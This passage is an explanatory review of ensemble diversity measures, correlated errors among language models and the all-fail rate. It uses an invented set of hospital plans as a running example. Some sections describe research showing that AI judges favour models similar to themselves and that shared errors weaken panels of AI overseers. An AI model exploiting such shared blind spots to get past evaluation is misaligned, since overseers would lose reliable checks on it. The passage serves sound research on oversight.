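A failure vector does not identify the cause, however. On the problem Factors and Factorials, Almeida and colleagues counted a test as hard if more than 20% of programs failed it. By this standard, 98 of the 99 tests were hard for commercial models and all 99 were hard for open-weight models, while the human failure rate on most tests was between 5% and 20%. The models' programs probably failed because they did not print their answers in the exact format the tests required. If so, the 98 hard tests are effectively 98 repeats of the same format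 check, and a clearer instruction about the format might remove most of the failures. The joint failure rate would look the same if the programs shared a mathematical error instead.

When Nogueira and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found that different failure vectors often had the same cause. The students who forgot the 180-degree case are an example. A joint failure rate therefore describes only the inputs tested, and a different mix could raise or lower it.

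### The cost of finding out

A failure vector requires many test runs and a way to recognise wrong results. Knight and Leveson used several hundred hours of computer time per program, across fifteen machines. Computing is now far cheaper, but someone still has to supply the correct answers. Ron and colleagues had to write a reference program and check it with 82 tests of its own.

Detecting rare failures takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000. Joint failures are usually rarer than failures of a single program. The 200-test screening had missed all the faults that Knight and Leveson describe.

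For open-ended plans, the lack of a reference answer is a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. Someone would have to list the conditions a plan might face and judge how well it would do in each. People who share the proposers' assumptions may leave out the conditions that make every plan fail.

The theory of difficulty applies to plans more easily than the measured ratios do, because it requires only that some conditions are harder to plan for than others. Proposers who cannot see one another's work are independent only in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and they can still overlook the same difficult condition. To do better, they must find different conditions difficult, and counting the models or prompts is not enough to establish that they do.

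## Ten ensemble statistics and the accuracy of a vote

The joint failure rate is one way to summarise two failure vectors. Machine-learning researchers have proposed many others for ensembles, groups of classifiers that decide together, usually by majority vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker collected ten of these statistics and tested whether they predict the accuracy of the vote. The results were mostly discouraging, and later work largely explains why.

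### Four measures for a pair

Call the shares of cases in the four cells of the two-by-two table a (both members right), b and c (only the first or only the second right) and d (both wrong). The pairwise measures are:

- Q-statistic: Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)
- Correlation coefficient: ρ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]
- Disagreement: b + c
- Double-fault, or the joint failure rate: d

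Q and the correlation are 0 for independent failures, positive if the members tend to fail together, and negative if they tend to fail in different cases. For a larger set, researchers average each measure over all pairs. These are the values for the invented hospital plans:

| Pair | Q | Correlation | Disagreement | Double-fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A with D | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
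| A with C | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C with D | −1 | −0.43 | 0.6 | 0 |

All four measures rank the pairs in the same order, but only because every plan fails equally often. When each plan has a failure rate of 0.3, disagreement is always 2 × (0.3 − d), where d is the joint failure rate, so disagreement gives no information beyond d.

Disagreement and the joint failure rate both depend on the members' accuracy, even when failures are independent. For two members that fail independently, disagreement is 0.5 if each fails half the time and 0.02 if each fails one time in a hundred. Q and the correlation are 0 in both cases.

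Another drawback of Q is that it equals 1 whenever one member fails only where the other also fails, however many more failures the other has. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a Virginia program had 323 failures, all on inputs where an Irvine program with 936 failures also failed. Their Q is 1, but their correlation is 0.59.

Q can also change sharply when one case is left out of a small set. If the hospital had not thought of condition 3, in which bulk copying overloads the old system, Q for plans A and C would be −1 instead of 0.11. The correlation would change less, from 0.05 to −0.29. People who assess plans will often have only a handful of conditions, so this is a practical objection to Q.

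### Six measures for a whole set

The other six measures start from the number of members that succeed in each case. Of the four hospital plans, three fail in each of conditions 1 to 3, one fails in each of conditions 4 to 6, and none fails in the rest.

| Measure | What it reflects | More diverse when | Hospital plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly members split between success and failure in each case | Higher | 0.30 |
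| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | The number of successes times the number of failures in each case | Higher | 0.11 |
| Interrater agreement | How far disagreement falls below the level expected by chance at the members' average accuracy | Lower | 0.29 |
| Difficulty | How much the share of members that succeed varies between cases | Lower | 0.10 |
| Generalised diversity | The chance that a second random member succeeds where the first fails | Higher | 0.50 |
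| Coincident failure diversity | How few members fail in the cases where at least one does | Higher | 0.67 |

The Kohavi-Wolpert variance is the average disagreement multiplied by a constant, which is 3/8 for four members. The difficulty measure corresponds to the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but is computed for a particular set. The all-fail rate is not among the ten measures.

Several of the measures, including Q and entropy, do not change if all successes and failures are swapped. In an example from Kuncheva and Whitaker, two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong. Entropy is 1, its maximum, and the vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one leaves entropy at 1 but makes the vote always wrong. An evaluator that could recognise a good classifier would succeed with either set.

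### Different outcomes and different answers

All ten measures compare which cases the members got right, so they require known outcomes. "Disagreement" can also mean the share of cases in which two members give different answers, which requires no answer key. If only two answers are possible, this share equals the disagreement measure among the ten, because exactly one of two differing answers must be right.

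With more than two possible answers, two members can be wrong in different ways. Suppose two members miss the same 40% of questions but never give the same wrong answer. Their answers disagree on 40% of questions, but their disagreement in correctness is 0, their double-fault is 0.4 and their Q is 1.

Differences among wrong answers can help a vote. If two of five members give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins with two votes. These differences do not help an evaluator that has to find a sound candidate, because every wrong candidate is unsound.

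This distinction matters especially for open-ended plans, which can fail in many ways. Measures of wording, meaning and decisions all compare the plans themselves, so they resemble disagreement between answers. Hospital plans A and D propose different methods in every condition, but their outcomes differ in only two of the ten conditions.

### Four experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker ran two experiments on artificial records of right and wrong answers and two on trained classifiers. The table gives the absolute values of the rank correlations.

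| Experiment | Sets compared | Between measures | Between diversity and the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated records | 3, 5 or 9 members, each about 60% or 70% accurate | At least 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All possible records | 563 sets of three members, each right on 18 of 30 cases | At least 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast cancer data | 14,700 sets of three trained classifiers | 0.26 to 1 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
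| Speech-sound and artificial data | Six groups of 500 sets of nine classifiers | Group averages of 0.56 to 0.97 | Group averages of 0.08 to 0.30 |

In the first experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker generated sets that covered a wide range of Q, with every pair in a set related to about the same degree. Under these conditions, any of the ten measures predicted how much the vote would improve on the best member. Sets with a negative Q did better than independent ones. The worst sets had members that were positively related but not identical. Some of these sets did worse than their best member, whereas a set of identical members matches it.

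The second experiment kept accuracy equal but allowed the pairs in a set to differ, and the correlations fell to about 0.5 for every measure except coincident failure diversity, which reached 0.74. In one set that illustrates why, the average Q of −0.16 suggests good diversity, but one pair has a Q of 0.75 and the other two have −0.72 and −0.50. The vote was right on 17 of the 30 cases, fewer than the 18 that each member got right alone. On every case, at least one member was right, so a perfect evaluator would have scored 30.

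For the third experiment, the researchers used ten measurements of breast tissue from each of 569 patients. They divided the measurements among three classifiers in every possible way that gave each classifier two to four, and trained the classifiers to tell benign from malignant masses. No diversity measure was useful for predicting how much the vote improved on the best classifier. For double-fault and difficulty, the relationship was even the opposite of the expected one, because sets of classifiers with more joint failures tended to gain slightly more.

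In the fourth experiment, some classifiers learned from random resamples of the training data, a method called bagging, and others had randomly chosen parameters. Among sets of classifiers with the same average accuracy, those with a lower Q did not have visibly more accurate votes. Double-fault was often the best predictor of vote accuracy, with a correlation that reached −0.95 for bagged neural networks on the speech sounds.

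Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that seeking diverse classifiers makes sense, but that nobody had yet found a way to measure diversity that helps to build better ensembles. They suggested that gains in practical problems may be too small for these measures to detect. They also acknowledged that the link might be stronger for methods such as boosting, which trains each new member to concentrate on cases that earlier members got wrong. They still recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and a value of zero has a clear meaning.

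### Why double-fault tracks accuracy

Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, compared the same ten measures with the accuracy of several methods of combining answers. They built 14,700 sets from the breast cancer data in the same way, and 560 sets from data on diabetes. Only double-fault and difficulty had a reasonably consistent relationship with accuracy on both datasets, and only for majority voting and naive Bayes, which treats the members' answers as independent evidence.

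| Measure | Correlation with vote accuracy, breast cancer | Correlation with vote accuracy, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Double-fault | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| Difficulty | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| Q | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Disagreement | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Shipp and Kuncheva suspected that double-fault and difficulty did better because they are not purely measures of diversity. The breast cancer results support this. A lower double-fault went with a more accurate vote, but also with a smaller gain over the best member. Accurate members rarely fail together and leave less for the vote to improve, so comparisons of double-fault need to control for capability.

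Shipp and Kuncheva also noted that it makes more sense to calculate the accuracy of a vote directly than to predict it from diversity. The same applies to plans, because anyone who has the failure vectors needed for Q can calculate the all-fail rate from them. A diversity statistic adds something only if it predicts results beyond those data, such as how the same proposers will do on a new task.

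### One sum behind six measures

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, showed that six of the ten measures can be calculated from the same three quantities. These are the size of the set, the average accuracy of its members, and the average of l² over the cases, where l is the number of members that fail in a case. The six measures are disagreement, double-fault, Kohavi-Wolpert variance, interrater agreement, generalised diversity and difficulty.

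Double-fault shows how this works. If l members fail in a case, they form l(l − 1)/2 pairs that fail together. For L members and N cases, the average double-fault is therefore:

DF = Σ l(l − 1) / [N × L(L − 1)]

For the four hospital plans, the three conditions with three failures contribute 6 each, for a total of 18, and the others contribute nothing. Dividing 18 by 10 × 4 × 3 gives 0.15, the average over the six pairs. The sum of l depends only on average accuracy, so sets of the same size and average accuracy can differ only in the sum of l².

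All six measures must therefore rank such sets in the same order. This largely explains why the measures were so similar in Kuncheva and Whitaker's second experiment, where accuracy was equal. Agreement among these six measures is not independent confirmation that a set is diverse.

If average accuracy is fixed, diversity is greatest when the same number of members fails in every case. The hospital plans average 1.2 failures per condition, so the closest possible arrangement has one failure in each of eight conditions and two in each of the other two.

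Tang and colleagues connected this to the margin, which is the share of votes for the right answer minus the share for wrong ones. Earlier theory had linked a larger minimum margin on the training cases to better guarantees on new cases. Maximum diversity also gives the largest minimum margin, but it is usually unattainable because the number of failures in a case must be a whole number. Below that maximum, more diversity does not necessarily raise the minimum margin, because the sum of l² depends on every case and the minimum margin depends only on the worst one.

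They also tested the measures for choosing ensemble members. On each of 11 data sets, they trained 300 classifiers, started with the most accurate on the training data, and added 149 others one at a time to maximize diversity. The resulting votes beat a single strong classifier on only two data sets, and by less than one percentage point. On heart disease data, choosing by disagreement gave an error rate of 26.2%, compared with 16.5% for double-fault and 16.0% for the best single classifier.

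This was a severe test because, after the first choice, the procedure ignored accuracy except where the diversity measure reflected it. The result is strong evidence against selecting members for diversity alone, but it doesn't rule out using diversity to choose among members of similar quality.

### Useful and harmful disagreement

Under majority voting, the effect of disagreement depends on whether the majority is right. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, proved the following for questions with two possible answers:

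vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the average share of members that dissent from a correct majority, counting cases with a wrong majority as zero. Bad diversity is the same quantity for wrong majorities. Dissenters are outvoted in both cases, so their errors do no harm when the majority is right, and their correct answers have no effect when it is wrong.

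*Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) describes two extreme patterns that show the difference. In both, three members are each right 60% of the time. In the pattern of success, exactly two members are right in 90% of cases and none is right in the other 10%. In the pattern of failure, exactly one member is right in 60% of cases and all three are right in the other 40%. The table gives the vote errors that Brown and Kuncheva calculated and adds the all-fail rate.

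| | Pattern of success | Pattern of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Q for each pair | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Joint failure rate for each pair | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Good diversity | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bad diversity | 0 | 0.2 |
| Error rate of the vote | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All-fail rate | 0.1 | 0 |

The pattern of success is much better for a vote, and it scores better on both Q and the joint failure rate. But a perfect evaluator would do better with the pattern of failure, because at least one member is always right and the evaluator can use that member's answer even when it is outvoted. In hospital conditions 1 and 2, for example, only plan C is correct, and the other plans outvote it.

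This limits how far these experiments apply to plan sets. A measure's correlation with vote accuracy, whether low or high, does not establish whether the measure is useful for choosing a plan. The pattern of failure helps only if the evaluator can identify the one sound candidate. An evaluator that tends to follow the majority would have much the same problems as a vote.

### Diversity as one term in the error

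Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, took a different approach. Instead of proposing another measure and looking for a correlation, they derived diversity from the error itself. For many ways of scoring predictions, and with a matching rule for combining them, they proved that:

expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

This leaves out the unavoidable noise in the data. Bias is the error in a member's typical prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is how much its predictions change between them. Diversity is how far the members' predictions spread around the combined prediction.

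Krogh and Vedelsby proved the simplest case, in which numerical forecasts are averaged, in the 1990s. The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the combined forecast. Suppose three people estimate that a job will take 8, 10 and 15 days, and it takes 12. The average estimate is 11, so its squared error is 1. The members' average squared error is 9.67 and their diversity is 8.67, and the difference is also 1.

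If the estimates had been 2, 11 and 20 days, diversity would be 54, more than six times as high. But the average squared error would be 55, so the squared error of the combined estimate would still be 1. Higher diversity reduces the combined error only if the members' average error rises by less than diversity does. Wood and colleagues therefore argue that designers should manage the balance between bias, variance and diversity rather than maximise diversity.

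When their experiments changed only the number of members, diversity accounted for at least 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble improved on its average member. When they kept ten decision trees but changed the trees' depth, which also changed their individual quality, the figure fell to about 59%. In another comparison, small neural networks were more diverse than large ones, but the large networks made the better ensemble.

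In *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, Lim and Durrant (2020) also obtained better predictions by considering diversity and accuracy together. Their model's main inputs are the members' average accuracy and the average correlation between their failures. On six real data sets, it predicted the accuracy of votes among up to 100 members to within five percentage points, and usually much more closely.

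Q worked less well in this model because it tended to overstate the members' dependence, which counts against Kuncheva and Whitaker's preference for it. The similarity of the members' answers, which can be computed without an answer key, overstated dependence even more. One likely reason is that accurate members often agree because both are right. However, the model assumes that members are equally accurate, and the ensembles had many similar members, so the model may not fit a handful of plans from different proposers as well.

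The general formula of Wood and colleagues does not hold when answers are scored only as right or wrong. They proved that the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's error then always depends on the correct answer, whatever rule combines the members. Suppose three members answer yes, yes and no. If yes is correct, the members' average error is one third and the majority vote is right, so voting helps. If no is correct, their average error is two thirds and the vote is wrong, so voting hurts, even though the answers are just as diverse.

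If plans are likewise judged only as successes or failures, no score based on their text alone can determine how much a set will gain from its diversity. A text score could still help predict that gain if plans with different text usually fail in different conditions.

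## How often language models are wrong together

Most questions have several possible wrong answers, so two language models can both fail a question without giving the same answer. Some measures track whether models fail on the same questions, some track whether they give the same answers, and some track both.

### Agreement when both models err

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. They excluded questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on many of those whether or not they share any weaknesses. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. The one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

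Helm questions have three wrong options, so if two models both answer wrongly and choose at random, they agree one time in three. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers chance agreement to 12.7%, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

However, two models that choose wrong answers independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, the two models agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Tempting options could therefore account for much of the 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, and Tieman and Markou estimate chance agreement separately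 for each question. Models that favour the same wrong option still share a weakness, but almost any pair would share it, so swapping one model for another might not remove it.

Some pairs of models agreed far more often than average. When both erred, two related Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they make different errors.

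Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how a pair's characteristics affect agreement. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last row is the sum of three of their coefficients.

| Characteristic of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 | +5.0 |

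On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than whether the same company made both models. One possible reason is that better models get the easier questions right, so the questions they both miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong. The regression cannot separate these explanations from a real convergence in the models' weaknesses.

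Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own for 450 résumé-job pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. Part of the correlation between forecasters may be unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors whichever side comes up.

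### Consequences for judging and hiring

Shared errors can mislead an evaluator as well as weaken a set of proposers. Kim and colleagues tested the effect on evaluators by having one model judge others, with an answer counted as correct if it matched the judge's own. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

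Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and approves another model's answer when it matches its own. A weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of them questions the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge therefore approves 60% + 12% = 72% of the weaker model's answers, 12 points too many. A stronger model answers 90% correctly, including every question the judge gets right. Both are wrong on 10% of questions, and if they again give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge approves 80% + 6% = 86% of the stronger model's answers, 4 points too few.

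An evaluator of plans could also assume that matching totals mean correct records. It would then approve hospital plans A, B and D, which fail because they rely on that assumption.

Adding judges helps less when they share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two responses is better. On the RewardBench benchmark, the errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model. A panel that mixes strong and weaker judges may therefore provide more independent evidence than a panel of strong judges from different developers, but the weaker judges make more errors.

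Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations show a similar tension between accuracy and diversity. In one, each firm used a model to rank 60 applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75^20). When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% received none. That figure reflects accuracy as well as error, because 20 perfect evaluators would all turn away the same 75% of applicants.

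In another simulation, each firm could hire one person. Among the arrangements that used models, firms did worst when they all used the same one and best when each used one of the latest models from several companies. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found a job did better on average when all firms used the same model, because favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

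### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. It is the chance that the two would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to those probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with n options, expected agreement is:

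p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer. The first term is chance agreement on right answers. The second is chance agreement on wrong answers, assuming each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and higher values mean more similarity.

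Subtracting expected agreement corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two independent models that are each right half the time. Raw agreement would make the accurate pair look much more alike.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Observed agreement is 0.61 and expected agreement is 0.505, so CAPA is 0.21. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model's preferred answer is right. It gives this pair the maximum score of 1, because both models get the first question right and the second wrong. It also counts two different wrong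 answers as agreement, whereas CAPA does not.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and in all 14 subjects of one of them, MMLU-Pro. CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty does not explain the rise. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar data for that training. All 130 models date from early 2025 or before, so the result does not show how similar current models are.

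Using models with different architectures may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is limited. Goel and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models of similar size and accuracy. Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, both transformers, had a CAPA of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for Llama 3.1 and a Mamba-based Falcon3 model. But for the versions without instruction tuning, the figures were 0.04 and 0.02, so both pairs were close to independent.

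Goel and colleagues also tested whether CAPA predicts how models judge and learn from one another. Nine models judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key and gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After controlling for the accuracy of the judged model, the correlation between CAPA and the judge's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In another experiment, stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones improved more when the two were less alike. These results support using CAPA to choose a judge or a teacher. Neither experiment tested whether sets with a low CAPA are more likely to contain a right answer.

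### Agreement and joint failure can diverge

Tieman and Markou object that CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. This is less of a flaw than it seems, because if two models have fixed accuracies, every extra question they both get right means another that they both get wrong. The bigger problem for plan sets is that CAPA combines whether the models fail on the same questions with whether they give the same wrong answers.

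The invented example below has two pairs of models. Every model is right on 80% of questions, each question has four options, and each model puts all its probability on one answer.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 70% |
| Only one right | 0% | 20% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20% | 0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0% | 10% |
| CAPA | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Agreement when both err | 0% | 100% |
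| Joint failure rate | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The models in the second pair are both wrong half as often, so an evaluator has more chances to find a sound candidate. Yet CAPA scores the pairs as equally similar, and the rate of agreement when both models err makes the second pair look far worse. Agreement on the same wrong answer matters more when an evaluator relies on consensus.

Both measures are also hard to apply to plans. Goel and colleagues offer a version of CAPA for free-form answers that counts only exact matches, but two proposers will almost never write the same plan word for word. Someone would first have to decide which plans count as the same, and that is the problem text and decision measures are meant to solve. The joint failure rate avoids this step because it only requires knowing whether each plan failed.

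### The all-fail rate and its ceiling

For larger sets, Goel and colleagues average agreement over all pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that such averages miss the all-fail rate, the quantity that limits what a set can achieve.

When every member gets a question wrong, any method that outputs one of their answers must be wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-fail rate, whether the method is a majority vote, an evaluator or a router (a program that decides which model should answer each question). A perfect selector reaches this limit. Chen notes that earlier research on classifiers established this limit.

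The largest possible gain over the best single member is that member's failure rate minus the all-fail rate. For the hospital plans, this is zero for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.3 for all four. Chen measured the gain for 15 models on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks. The best model was right on 92.3% of questions and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7%, but none of the four routers Chen tried achieved a meaningful share of that gain. One router, a language model, sent every question to the best model. An evaluator of plans has an advantage over these routers because it can read the candidates before it chooses.

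### Why pairs are not enough

Pairwise statistics do not determine the all-fail rate of three or more plans. An example in Chen's proof applies to three plans, here called X, Y and Z. Four conditions are equally likely, and the table lists the plans that fail in each.

| Condition | If an even number always fails | If an odd number always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | Z |
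| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | X |

In both columns, each plan fails in two of the four conditions and each pair fails together in one. Since 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, the failures of each pair are exactly independent. The correlation, the Q-statistic, disagreement and double-fault are the same in both columns. So are all six measures that Tang and colleagues reduced to a single sum, because the squared numbers of failures per condition add up to 12 in both. But the three plans never all fail together in the first column, while in the second they do so a quarter of the time, compared with one eighth if all three were fully independent.

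As with the patterns of success and failure, the better column depends on the method of choosing. A perfect evaluator never fails in the first column and fails 25% of the time in the second. If only two answers are possible, a majority vote on whether to trust a shared answer would be wrong 75% of the time in the first column and 25% in the second.

### Measuring the rate for 67 models

Chen then compared the all-fail rates of real models with predictions from their pairwise records. The largest test gave MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted.

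The predictions came from a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that gives each language model a hidden score on every question. The scores follow correlated bell curves, and a language model errs when its score falls below a threshold. Individual accuracies determine the thresholds and pairwise records determine the correlations, so the all-fail rate is predicted rather than fitted. The predicted rate was 2.1% with a single average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair.

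| Task | Models | Questions | Questions all models failed | All-fail rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0% to about 3%) |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

On MATH-500, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the simpler prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. In programming, it was 3.1 times the prediction, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.2. Treating the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers as the correlation between hidden scores would have inflated the MATH-500 gap to a factor of 32, and Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake.

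Chen attributes the gap to questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of questions, and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 5% + 95% × 4% = 8.8% of questions. Ten models all fail on almost exactly 5%, and adding more models cannot lower the rate below 5%. A Gaussian copula has no such lower limit, so it increasingly underestimates the joint failure rate as the set grows. In random subsets of the 67 models, its prediction matched the observed rate for two models and fell further below it as models were added. The shortfall may therefore be small for a handful of plans.

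Faulty grading could produce the same pattern, because a wrong answer key or an unusual answer format can make every model appear to fail. An earlier version of Chen's grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The best model scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, which is low for leading models in 2026, so some of the 17 problems may have been hard to grade rather than hard to solve. Faulty grading is less likely to explain the programming result, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests, but that result rests on just five problems.

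*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports a counterexample to the gap. For 12 models answering multiple-choice medical questions, a Gaussian copula closely matched how often different numbers of models failed together. This is compatible with Chen's results, where the all-fail rate was at or near zero on multiple-choice science questions and the gap was smaller in smaller sets.

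Chen asked the same science questions with answer options and without them, and the all-fail rate rose from zero to 12.7% without them. Guessing is a likely reason, since 18 models guessing at random among four options would all miss only 0.6% of the time. The number of models may also have contributed, because the multiple-choice test had nearly three times as many, and adding models can only lower an all-fail rate.

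The free-response figure depends on the grading. A panel of five models judged the answers by majority vote. The all-fail rate would have been 24.1% if all five judges had to agree that an answer was correct, and 3.8% if one judge had been enough. Free-response results are the better guide to plans, because plans have no list of options to guess from. Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every candidate plan fails.

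### Mixed and repeated models

Chen used MMLU-Pro to test whether several different models do better than several attempts by one good model, taking majority votes among three answers. The mixed sets came from six models with accuracies of 74% to 86.5%, and the repeated answers came from the best single model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated attempts.

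The mixed sets were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen divided the repeated samples in 60 different ways, and the mixed sets were more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. The divisions reused the same answers, so they were not independent experiments. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

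Majority voting required models of similar quality. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of unequal quality. Because weaker models outvoted the strong one, majority voting did worse than the best member of the group, by an average of 10 points on the harder benchmark and 2 points on the easier ones.

### Applying the ceiling to plans

The ceiling holds only if the method must choose one candidate and use it unchanged. An evaluator that combines parts of several plans can succeed where every one of them fails. For example, if one plan fails in a power cut only because it loses records and another only because staff cannot log in, a new plan could combine the first plan's login system with the second's method of copying records. An evaluator that repairs a plan, or an executor that changes course when something goes wrong, can also succeed where every candidate fails.

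Combining plans does not help if they all lack the necessary part. Hospital plans A and D both rely on matching totals, so no mixture of the two detects corrupted entries that leave the totals unchanged. Combining plans can also cause new failures, because steps that work separately may conflict.

Estimating the all-fail rate for plans takes more conditions than people are likely to have. If four plans faced ten randomly chosen conditions and at least one plan worked in each, the 95% interval for the all-fail rate would still extend to 31%. Conditions that someone thought up, like those in the hospital example, are not a random sample, so that interval would not apply to them.

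## Ensemble statistics after controlling for accuracy

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, applied a capability control to five diversity measures, asking how well each predicts the gain from a majority vote before and after the adjustment for accuracy. (This is not the Kim who led the 2025 study of correlated errors.)

### Five measures and two identities

Two of the measures are disagreement and double-fault. The other three are:

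- Strict diversity, the share of cases in which at least one of two members fails.
- Jaccard error overlap, the number of cases in which both members fail divided by the number in which at least one does.
- Focal diversity, which Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-TOPLA*, introduced to help choose which models to combine.

Focal diversity is the mean of a score calculated for each member, using only the cases in which that member fails. If F of the k members fail in a case, the score uses the averages of F/k and F(F − 1)/[k(k − 1)] over those cases. It is one minus the ratio of the second average to the first. Focal diversity is 0 if the members always fail together and 1 if no two ever fail together. In the invented hospital example, plan A fails in three conditions, and plan D also fails in two of them. The two averages for A are 0.83 and 0.67, so its score is 0.2. Plan D has the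 same score.

| Pair | Disagreement | Double-fault | Strict diversity | Jaccard overlap | Focal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| A with D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A with C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C with D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Two identities link the first three measures. Let b and c be the shares of cases that only the first or only the second member gets right, and d the share that both get wrong. At least one member fails in b + c + d of the cases, so:

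strict diversity = disagreement + double-fault

The first member's error rate is c + d and the second's is b + d. Averaging them gives:

mean error = double-fault + ½ × disagreement

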